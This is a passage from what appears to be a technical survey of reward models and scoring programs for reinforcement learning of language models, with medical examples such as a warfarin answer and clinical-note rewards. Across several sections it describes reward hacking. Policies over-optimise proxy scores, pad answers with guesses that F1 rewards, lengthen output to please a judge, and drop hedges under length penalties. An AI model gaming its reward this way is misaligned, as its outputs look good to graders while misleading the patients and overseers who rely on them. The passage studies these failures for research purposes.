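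Correcting one problem can also create another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and the reward model that leads RewardBench 2, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty had changed neither. They argue that hedging takes words and reward models score it lower, so a policy penalized for length drops hedges first. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so an evaluation limited to such questions would have missed these changes.

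Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it, because the outcome depends partly on the policy that training starts from. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough information to tell which had happened. They recommend using the corrected model to train a policy or select answers, then measuring length, confidence and flattery together.

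### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Measuring it with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

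They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and falls to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

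Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Larger and smaller policies reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance. The KL penalty, which developers add to limit over-optimisation, did not improve the gold score at any given distance and only had the effect of stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the curves. If a proxy score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then choosing answers that score one point higher raises quality by half a point on average. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. It falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as answers move away from the training data. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better within the training data,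 and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where that holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case with three possible answers in which the worst one has the highest score but appears only 2% of the time. The reward looks sound on ordinary samples, but strong optimisation still moves the policy toward the worst answer.

The weak point of the 2022 experiment is its gold model, which was a reward model of the same family as the proxies and may have shared their errors. The set-up also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people need. Later work has extended the result but mostly kept the artificial gold standard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference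 pairs, with no separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall with rubric rewards on medical prompts.

The curve is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount on every answer. This proxy still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

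Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from a different family than the proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain a proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

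Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a policy can safely use grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. This does not necessarily set a limit for GRPO, because Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, and Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain.

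Collecting new preferences on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model adds the unfamiliar answers to its training data. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing a run into k such rounds adds β × d × ln k to the final gold score, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later experiments in which retraining slowed over-optimisation, with diminishing gains. Each round also takes additional rater time.

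### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

*Chasing the Tail* examines which reward model errors harm training. Its theory ranks the starting policy's answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and assumes that the reward model misorders some of them. Training with a KL penalty of strength τ ideally multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/τ), apart from a common factor, where r is the reward model's score for that answer. At τ = 0.1, the multiplier for an answer scored 1.0 is about 150 times that for an answer scored 0.5, so the reward model's scores for the top answers affect training far more than its scores for the rest.

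Suppose a reward model orders the worse half of the answers correctly but reverses the better half. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, average quality rises from 0.50 to about 0.63 as the penalty weakens, because the policy shifts away from the worse half. Quality then falls back toward 0.50 as the policy settles on the highest-scoring answer, which is actually middling. If the model reverses the worse half instead, quality keeps rising toward 1. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ranking the top 10% correctly is enough to approach the best possible result at moderate divergence, even if the model misranks everything else.

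The theory explains why scoring errors among the best answers are harmful, but it doesn't cover every kind of error found in real reward models. It assumes that a score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always tie. This leaves out length bias, where the longer of two equally good answers gets a higher score.

In the accompanying experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote rubric criteria from each prompt alone. The resulting scores agreed with its own direct preferences on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, and good answers often tied. For example, two answers that correctly diagnosed a dangerous clot in a vein behind the eyes each scored 18 out of 20. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare such pairs and add criteria that separated them. One new criterion required urgent imaging, which only one answer mentioned,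 and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

After several rounds of this with answers from a range of strong models, agreement on the harder pairs rose to 47.9%. A policy trained on the refined rubrics scored 0.351 on HealthBench, compared with 0.300 for one trained on the original rubrics, and in longer runs its performance started to decline later. The HealthBench result is stronger evidence than the agreement figure because it rests on physicians' criteria, whereas GPT-4.1 generated both the rubric criteria and the preferences they had to match.

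### Reward models that write out their reasons

The learned reward models described so far are *scalar* models, which output only a number. A *generative reward model* writes an assessment and then gives a score or picks the better answer. Developers train it on preferences or examples of written judgements. An LLM judge can produce the same kind of text without that training, and its standard comes from its prompt and general knowledge.

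*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares these graders on RM-Bench, where they must pick the better of two answers. In the hard section, the worse answer has the more appealing style. In the paper's own system, a model trained for the task writes a few criteria for each pair of answers and passes them to a judge. The judge is either Qwen3-8B without further training or a version trained on 3,000 written judgements. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

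| Grader | Type | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.8 | 44.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 89.0 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Generative | 84.6 | 57.0 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Generative | 91.7 | 76.1 |
| CDRRM-8B, untrained judge | LLM judge with generated criteria | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| CDRRM-8B, trained judge | Generative with generated criteria | 90.0 | 81.0 |

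Both scalar models did worse than chance when style favored the wrong answer, and having 70 billion parameters did not help. Training the judge made almost no difference here, which suggests most of the benefit came from having explicit criteria. However, the scalar models in the table are older than those in which Fein and colleagues found the opposite length bias, and choosing between fixed answers is easier than resisting exploitation by a policy during training. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward model with the best benchmark score produced the weakest policy.

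A reward model that gives written reasons can still judge by an unsound standard. Jia and colleagues argue that generative reward models learn from noisy and often synthetic preferences, pick up shortcuts from them and can lose some of their original general judgement. The principles behind these models' verdicts remain implicit in the weights, so the models can fail on unfamiliar answers much as scalar models do. Jia and colleagues have a stake in the argument, since their own system uses an untrained judge with written guidelines.

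A written assessment of the warfarin answers would at least let a clinician see whether the grader had checked for any mention of the signs of bleeding. If it had not, the clinician could add that requirement to an LLM judge's prompt in a minute, while either kind of learned reward model would need new training examples. Written assessments take more computation, because a scalar model scores an answer in one pass, while a grader that writes its reasons may first generate hundreds of tokens for every answer in a training run.

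## What replaces the missing labels

A scoring program encodes requirements, such as that the answer mention signs of bleeding, so its author never has to rate an answer. The program can take supporting material to check against, in addition to the question and the answer.

### A program for the warfarin question

The program below assumes that a hospital has a patient leaflet about warfarin and that a clinician has listed two points every answer should cover: why the blood test is necessary and which signs of bleeding need urgent care. JUDGE stands for a call to a language model.

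```
 1  function score(question, answer, leaflet, must_include):
 2      if word_count(answer) > 400: return 0
 3      readable  = 1 if reading_grade(answer) <= 8 else 0
 4      claims    = JUDGE("List the factual claims in this answer.", answer)
 5      if claims is empty: return 0
 6      supported = [JUDGE("Does the leaflet support this? 1 or 0", c, leaflet)
                     for c in claims]
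 7      included  = [JUDGE("Does the answer cover this? 1 or 0", p, answer)
                     for p in must_include]
 8      clear     = JUDGE("Could a patient follow this? 0 to 1", question, answer)
 9      return 0.4 * mean(supported) + 0.4 * mean(included)
               + 0.1 * readable + 0.1 * clear
```

Lines 2 and 3 are deterministic. The reading grade formula uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Lines 4, 6, 7 and 8 depend on a judge model, which may give a different verdict on a second try. Lines 5 and 9 apply simple logic and arithmetic to the judge's output. Only the readability check earns points without the judge, so 90% of the available reward depends on the judge.

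Suppose the judge finds support for every claim in both warfarin answers, both pass the readability check, and the judge rates A 0.9 and B 0.8 for clarity. A covers both points on the clinician's list and scores 0.99. B omits the bleeding signs and scores 0.78. If the clinician had also listed diet and follow-up visits, A would cover two of the four points and score 0.79, while B would cover three and score 0.88. Training would then favour B instead of A, even though only the list had changed and the code was the same.

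Checking one point at a time takes many judge calls. An answer with 12 claims needs 16 calls, so a run that grades 320,000 such answers needs about five million. A developer can put several checks into one prompt. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research reports and coding work and found that combining checks this way saves computation but loses some accuracy.

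### Graders in commercial training services

Several companies have sold this kind of training as a service, usually called reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Graders* lists the graders its customers can combine. A string check compares two pieces of text and returns 0 or 1. A text-similarity grader measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference. A score-model grader prompts another model for a number, and a Python grader runs the customer's own code. A "multigrader" combines the results with a formula.

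The worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security. Each response has a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. A string check compares the verdict with the correct one, GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the two scores each make up half the reward. GPT-4o's prompt contains the company's security policy, a reference explanation and eight sample answers with their scores. One sample correctly states that the company follows European privacy law, but gets 0.75 because it leaves out the compliance reports that customers can request.

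The warfarin program, as written, would not work on this service because OpenAI's Python graders have no network access to call a judge, and a multigrader's formula only does arithmetic on a fixed set of grades. A customer would have to ask one judge to check all the claims together. Amazon's version is more flexible. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, customers can supply a function that calls outside services and other models and runs for up to 15 minutes.

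OpenAI is closing its service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on May 7, 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used fine-tuning, and on January 6, 2027 remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs. OpenAI also scheduled o4-mini, the only model listed in its guide as supported for this training, to shut down on October 23, 2026. Other companies were still expanding their services this year. In February AWS (2026) announced that Bedrock customers could train Qwen models and OpenAI's open-weight ones. In April Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models as judges to its service, which accepts one grader per job, though that grader can be a multigrader, according to Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning*.

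### Where the information comes from

A grader that works without labels still needs information about what to look for, such as the bleeding signs that answer B omits. The question itself provides a little of this information. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, describes criteria taken directly from the user's instructions, such as a requested length or format. The patient's question about warfarin shows that an answer must explain the test, but it does not mention bleeding, so the grader needs another source for that criterion.

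One possible replacement is a source document, such as the hospital's leaflet or the security policy in OpenAI's example. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived criteria from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Their judge could consult supporting material that the model being trained never saw, so the model could not earn points by copying it. After GRPO training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics. It also scored higher than it had before training on four reasoning tests unrelated to the documents, but that comparison alone cannot show whether the documents mattered or whether other rewards would have had the same effect. A document also contains far more than any one answer should. The leaflet may have forty facts, and someone still has to decide which ones this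 patient needs.

A rubric based on a reference answer adopts the judgments of whoever wrote that answer. Gunjal and colleagues had a model turn reference answers into rubrics, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents and recommends starting with about 150. The rubric makes "about 150" an essential requirement and gives it the highest weight. An answer that gave reasons for a different starting dose would lose those points, and if the reference were wrong, training would teach the policy the same mistake.

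Experts can also write the criteria themselves, as physicians did for HealthBench. This takes hours per question, but the same list can be used to grade every answer to that question, so the experts' work grows with the number of questions instead of the number of answers.

The cheapest source is a stronger model, which can write the criteria or judge answers without them. Its mistakes are the hardest to notice because there is no document or list to compare its verdicts with. It may also miss more of the policy's errors as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker with no reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

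Most systems combine these sources. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics that drew on both a model's knowledge and a reference answer, and these rubrics trained a better policy than ones written without the reference. Developers also need a few labels to test the grader, even if they use none in training. OpenAI advises customers to collect answers that experts have already ranked and check that the judge ranks them the same way.

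### Three meanings of "subjective"

When researchers call explanation a subjective task, as they often do, "subjective" can refer to three different problems, and a scoring program handles some of them better than others.

Some questions have several answers that competent readers would accept, and the difficulty is recognising them. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows how badly a comparison of wording can do this, even for answers of a few words. The task is to name the most likely diagnosis or outcome in a medical case, and the grader gives 85% of the weight to similarity of spelling and 15% to an exact match. "Gallstone ileus" scored only 0.82 because the reference had "gall stone ileus", while "hypopituitarism" scored 0.48 against "pituitary adenoma", a different condition. Grading against criteria handles this problem well because an answer can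 cover a point in any words.

In other cases, readers agree about quality but cannot say what produces it. Ten patients might all find one explanation of warfarin easier to follow than another, yet give ten different reasons or none. Learned reward models have an advantage here because they can be trained on the choices alone. A scoring program can use a judge to decide whether the answer is clear, as line 8 does, but the judge's standard for clarity remains unstated.

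Finally, competent readers may disagree, and then no grader can match them all. HealthBench has unusually good data on this because more than one physician often judged whether the same answer met the same criterion. OpenAI found that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that its judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians at similar rates. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts behind those figures, from 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer, nearly always judged by exactly two physicians. The implied agreement of 77.5% is higher than OpenAI's range, probably because OpenAI's measure gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, and "met" is much more common.

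Even the 77.5% agreement could be largely due to chance. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians who gave verdicts at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore roughly 0.36. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.83 with human graders when it compared short exam answers with a reference.

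Differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for another 15.8%. The remaining 82% depends on the particular case or on chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

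Genuine uncertainty in medicine seems to matter less than missing information. Other physicians had already sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty when the evidence is unclear. They agree less easily when they don't know enough about the patient to decide what the answer needed to cover. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* calls a task "too fuzzy" if two careful people often disagree about the solution, and recommends adding context or splitting the task until experts agree. Rewriting the questions this way would remove only part of the disagreement, though, because the type of uncertainty explains about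 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

### Whether these rewards are "verifiable"

Gunjal and colleagues present rubric rewards as a generalisation of verifiable ones. In their formula, each criterion has a weight *w* and a verdict *c*, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

reward = sum of (w × c) ÷ sum of w

If a rubric's only criterion is "matches the answer key", with a weight of 1, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Exact checking is therefore arithmetically the same as a rubric with one criterion, but the formula assumes every verdict *c* is correct. An exact check gets *c* by comparing the answer with a key. In the medical experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer met each criterion, and its judgment may be wrong.

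Exact checkers make mistakes too, but they differ from judges of subjective quality in how people can settle a dispute about a verdict. If a program rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", anyone can show that the two are equal. But two judges who disagree about whether an explanation is clear enough for a patient have no key to consult.

The choice of judge also affects training results. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which calls medicine a "non-verifiable" domain, trained the same small Qwen model with the same rubrics and five different judges. The trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training, so the gap between the highest and lowest trained scores was about half the largest gain from training. Each judge read the entire rubric and gave one overall rating, so some of the spread may come from how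 the judges weighed the criteria rather than from disagreement about whether answers met them. Judges that gave a separate verdict on each criterion might have differed less.

Sources use the term "verifiable" inconsistently. Bhattarai and colleagues call their criteria verifiable even though a language model applies them. Chen and colleagues include verifiability in their definition of a rubric, but they mean that evaluators can check each criterion separately and get reproducible results. OpenAI requires tasks to have "verifiable answers" and on the same page recommends an LLM judge when code isn't enough. Amazon reserves the term for rule-based graders on objective tasks and calls judge-based rewards "AI feedback". *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also ties verifiable rewards to deterministic checks and a known truth.

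Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, treats verifiability as a matter of degree that depends on whether everyone agrees what a good solution is, how quickly and easily someone can check one, and how closely the check tracks real quality. Degrees suit scoring programs better than a single label, because the lines of one program can differ widely in how verifiable they are. The word limit in the warfarin program is fully verifiable. Whether an answer mentions black stools is nearly as verifiable, since two readers will rarely disagree about it. Whether a patient could follow the answer is much less so. Calling the whole reward verifiable would imply that the judge's opinion on clarity is as verifiable as the word count. There is also a practical reason to keep them apart. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns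 that changes as small as the order of the options can shift a judge's results by as much as the gains researchers report, and recommends code wherever code can do the check.

### The argument for the substitute

The case for training on a scoring program instead of labels rests on four premises, each open to an obvious doubt.

1. People can state what makes an explanation good as a list of criteria. The doubt is that some qualities resist being put into words, and that any list omits whatever its author did not think of. A clinician who forgot about bleeding would produce a program that gives answer B full marks for completeness.

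2. Each criterion is easier to judge than the answer as a whole. This is plausible for "lists the signs of bleeding" but not for "is clear", which may be as hard to judge as overall quality. The physicians who split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases were already judging one criterion at a time, so breaking an answer into criteria does not guarantee agreement.

3. The combined score ranks answers as competent readers would. Even if every verdict is right, the weights may be wrong. Nothing justifies the 0.4 and 0.1 in the warfarin program except that they looked reasonable, and a weighted sum lets a well-phrased answer make up for a dangerous omission. GRPO makes this premise more demanding, because the answers in a group are often close in quality.

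4. The ranking stays accurate while a policy trains against it. A developer can test the first three premises on a fixed collection of answers, but over-optimisation appears only during training. Under one of the five judges that Liu and colleagues compared, the average answer grew from 1,610 characters to 4,742. OpenAI's advice is to compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, since a policy that has learned to exploit the judge will do well with the judge and badly with the experts.

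## Scoring correctness and completeness

The warfarin program checks an answer's claims against a leaflet, then checks whether the answer includes the points on a clinician's list. Researchers have developed these two checks into claim-level scoring. This method breaks a text into *claims*, each a single factual statement, and counts how many of an answer's claims are correct and how many of the necessary claims it includes.

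### Precision, recall and F1

The method needs a source to check against, such as the leaflet. The grader, usually an LLM judge, then works in four steps.

1. It extracts the claims from the source. "Warfarin slows clotting, so tell your dentist you take it" contains two.
2. It extracts the claims from the answer in the same way.
3. For each claim in the answer, it decides whether the source *entails* it, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. The share that passes is the *precision*.
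4. For each claim in the source, it decides whether the answer entails it. The share that passes is the *recall*.

The usual way to combine the two is F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. An answer that contains one of the ten expected claims and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18.

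Suppose the leaflet contains 10 claims and the policy writes a short answer and a long one:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 8 | 14 |
| Claims the leaflet supports | 7 | 11 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 | 3 |
| Leaflet claims covered, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.875 | 0.786 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Each answer has more supported claims than the number of leaflet claims it covers, because two claims in an answer can restate parts of the same leaflet claim. The long answer scores higher even though it has three unsupported claims and the other has one. GRPO would then reinforce all three unsupported claims along with the rest of the answer.

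F1 counts all claims equally, so whether it ranks the two answers correctly for a patient depends on what the claims are. The long answer is better if its unsupported claims are harmless remarks that the leaflet omits and the short answer leaves out the signs of bleeding. But if one of those unsupported claims is an instruction to take a double dose after missing one, the short answer is safer, however much else the long one covers, because a patient can't easily pick out one dangerous instruction from a page of sound advice.

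F0.5, a standard variant that gives precision more weight, still puts the long answer slightly ahead, 0.81 to 0.80. Deducting 0.07 from F1 for each unsupported claim would reverse the order, but it would do so even if the claims were harmless. The grader would have to judge how much harm each error or omission could do.

F1 also rewards guessing. Suppose each supported claim covers exactly one claim in the source. If *s* is the number of supported claims, *a* the number of claims in the answer and *r* the number in the source, F1 is 2s ÷ (a + r). Adding a claim that has probability *p* of being supported and new changes the expected score to 2(s + p) ÷ (a + r + 1), which is higher whenever *p* is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.78, a policy gains on average by adding any claim with more than a 39% chance of being right. A policy writing from memory could therefore raise its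 expected reward by adding claims that are more likely to be wrong than right.

### Clinical notes from conversations

Claim-level scoring in medicine began as a way to evaluate text. *DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scored machine-written clinical notes against human-written ones. It used precision to measure conciseness, on the assumption that a human-written note contains only what matters, so any claim found only in the machine-written note is either false or superfluous.

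*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turns DocLens into a reward, using the doctor-patient conversation as the source instead of human-written notes. This makes training data much cheaper, but precision no longer measures conciseness, because a trivial remark from the conversation now counts as supported. Recall also rewards the policy for repeating whatever the judge extracted from the conversation, whether or not it belongs in a note.

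GPT-4o extracts the claims from each conversation once and stores them. During training, the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes three notes for each conversation in a standard format that covers what the patient reports, what the examination found, the assessment and the plan. GPT-4o then extracts the claims from each note, and the reward is the F1 score multiplied by 10. The paper describes precision in two ways, as the share of a note's claims that the conversation supports and as the share that match the stored claims. If the second description is accurate, a correct claim counts as an error whenever GPT-4o failed to extract it from the conversation.

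The researchers used 1,000 conversations, 800 for training and 200 for testing. They also tested on ACI-Bench, a separate collection not used in training.

| Test and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, untrained | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Test set, GRPO | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| Test set, GRPO with gate | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| ACI-Bench, untrained | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
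| ACI-Bench, GRPO | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |
| ACI-Bench, GRPO with gate | 0.896 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

Precision and recall rose together, so the policy did not simply write more and make more errors. On the test set, the share of unsupported claims fell from about 16% to 10%. The trained model still left out 31% of the claims in the conversation, though some of those may not have belonged in a note. The main weakness of these results is that the test uses the same measure as the reward. The system prompt also told the model that its note would receive an F1 score and that the goal was to maximise it.

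The gate in the table sets the reward to zero when F1 is below 0.6. This version of GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the gate can make updates much larger. Suppose three notes have F1 scores of 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66. Without the gate, their rewards differ from the average by −0.4, 0 and +0.4. With it, the first reward drops to zero and the differences become −4.3, +1.9 and +2.3. The policy then moves sharply away from the first note, even though one or two different verdicts could have raised its F1 to 0.6. If every note in a group falls below 0.6, all the rewards are zero and the group produces no update.

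Jhaveri and colleagues report that the gate cut training by a third, since the gated model scored about as well after two passes through the data as the ungated model did after three. They do not report the ungated model's score after two passes, which might have been just as high.

As a further check, GPT-5 compared the trained and untrained models' notes on ACI-Bench. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity, and found fewer omissions and invented statements in them. The two were nearly tied on factuality, although the paper's abstract lists factuality among the gains. The comparison was not blind, because GPT-5's prompt labelled one note "Base" and the other "GRPO", which could have revealed which one the researchers expected to be better.

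### How deterministic the score is

The reward that Jhaveri and colleagues call deterministic could still give the same note different scores. The arithmetic is deterministic, and storing the conversation's claims keeps one input constant, but GPT-4o has to divide every new note into claims and decide what entails what. If it treats "no fever or cough" as one claim on one occasion and two on another, the note's precision can change. The paper does not report scoring the same note twice to see how much the result varies.

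A judge that gives the same scores every time could still be wrong. When Xie and colleagues computed DocLens scores with GPT-4 and with the open model Mistral, the two judges scored the same note higher in only about 78% of pairs. In one example, the reference note described a heart murmur as unchanged. Mistral gave credit to a note that mentioned the murmur but omitted that it was unchanged, while GPT-4 and the medical experts did not.

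The experts' judgements support using GPT-4 to measure recall. On pairs of notes that GPT-4's claim recall and a word-overlap measure ranked differently, claim recall had correlations of 0.79 and 0.73 with the experts' completeness scores for two sections of the note, compared with 0.33 and −0.39 for the word-overlap measure. However, the experts assessed only completeness, so the study provides no comparable evidence for precision, the part of the score that should catch invented statements.

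Judges disagree most about whether an unmentioned finding should count as absent. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A second model saw only the checklist and decided whether it supported a sentence from a radiology report. For example, the sentence might be "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) when the checklist doesn't mention effusion. Acceptance rates for such sentences ranged from 1% to 97% across eight checking models, even though all the sentences in this comparison agreed with the labels.

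This disagreement changed how much training appeared to help. On the same saved checklists, adding "absent" for every unmentioned finding raised the improvement measured by one checker from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points and lowered the improvement measured by another from 7.0 to 3.1. Clinical notes contain many similar statements, such as "no chest pain", so a note's claim score depends partly on how the judge treats things that nobody mentioned.

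### Rewards that do not check claims

Some systems reward what they call faithfulness or completeness without checking any claims, which makes the reward cheaper and easier to reproduce. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, aimed to reward accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness without human annotation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on medical exam questions with this reward:

reward = 10 × accuracy + reasoning + 0.5 × consistency

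Accuracy is 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise. The reasoning term gives 1 point for separating intuitive reasoning, analytical reasoning and the conclusion in the required layout, and another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning. Consistency is the share of tokens that are relevant, which excludes text in another language, for example. The correct letter is worth 10 of the 12 available points, and people wrote the answer key. The 0.5 bonus is the same whether the conclusion cites a true or a false statement from the reasoning.

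Gu and colleagues also trained models with a standard reward for correct answers and the general reasoning format. For some models they first fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5 then counted the sound, relevant claims and the hallucinations in each answer. These are the averages on MedQA, the exam collection that supplied the training questions:

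| Training | Accuracy (%) | Sound claims | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.95 | 6.38 | 0.69 |
| Standard reward | 50.35 | 6.85 | 1.21 |
| New reward | 52.41 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuning, then standard reward | 51.07 | 11.09 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning, then new reward (Clinical-R1-3B) | 53.07 | 12.95 | 0.76 |

The new reward did better than the standard one on every measure in the table. Accuracy also improved on two datasets outside the training data. After fine-tuning, the model trained with the new reward reached 58.1% on MedMCQA, compared with 48.9% for the standard reward, and 16.1% on the much harder MedXpertQA, compared with 12.6%. But much of the increase in sound claims came from fine-tuning. On MedXpertQA, the fine-tuned model with the standard reward made more sound claims than Clinical-R1-3B, 12.07 to 10.66.

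All the trained models hallucinated more per answer than the untrained one on all three collections. Clinical-R1-3B also made about twice as many sound claims on MedQA, so the share of counted claims that were hallucinated fell from roughly 10% to 6%. As with the long warfarin answer, a better ratio or a higher score can accompany more errors. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' counts may not match human judgement and that human evaluation is still necessary.

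DobicVLM, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, has a reward that really is deterministic. Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026), in *DobicVLM*, fine-tuned the medical model MedGemma-4B on about 1,000 images and reports from one health facility, then trained it with GRPO. The reward has four parts:

- 30% for the correct section headings
- 30% for an anatomical checklist, scored as the share of listed terms, such as "cardiac silhouette", that appear in the report
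- 35% for word overlap between the report's conclusion, called the impression, and the one a doctor wrote
- 5% for a length between 80 and 450

The checklist rewards a report for mentioning the heart, whether or not it describes the heart correctly. The word-overlap term has a similar weakness, since "no sign of pneumonia" shares most of its words with "sign of pneumonia". The word-overlap term also requires a doctor's report for every training image, so this reward still needs labels even though it doesn't need a judge.

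Four Nigerian physicians, two of them radiologists, rated reports on 69 new cases without knowing which model had written them. The figures are the percentages they found acceptable:

| Quality | MedGemma-4B | DobicVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the impression | 26.3 | 27.2 |
| Medical terminology | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| Freedom from hallucination | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| Completeness | 62.7 | 60.2 |
| Appropriate referral | 48.3 | 30.9 |

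Completeness fell slightly even though nearly a third of the reward was for the anatomical checklist. Most of these differences are too small to mean much with 69 cases, but the fall in appropriate referrals is large. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that rewarding overlap with the impression drew the model away from separate recommendations. They did not test the model after fine-tuning alone, so either stage of training could have caused the decline.

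### Support in a source and truth in the world

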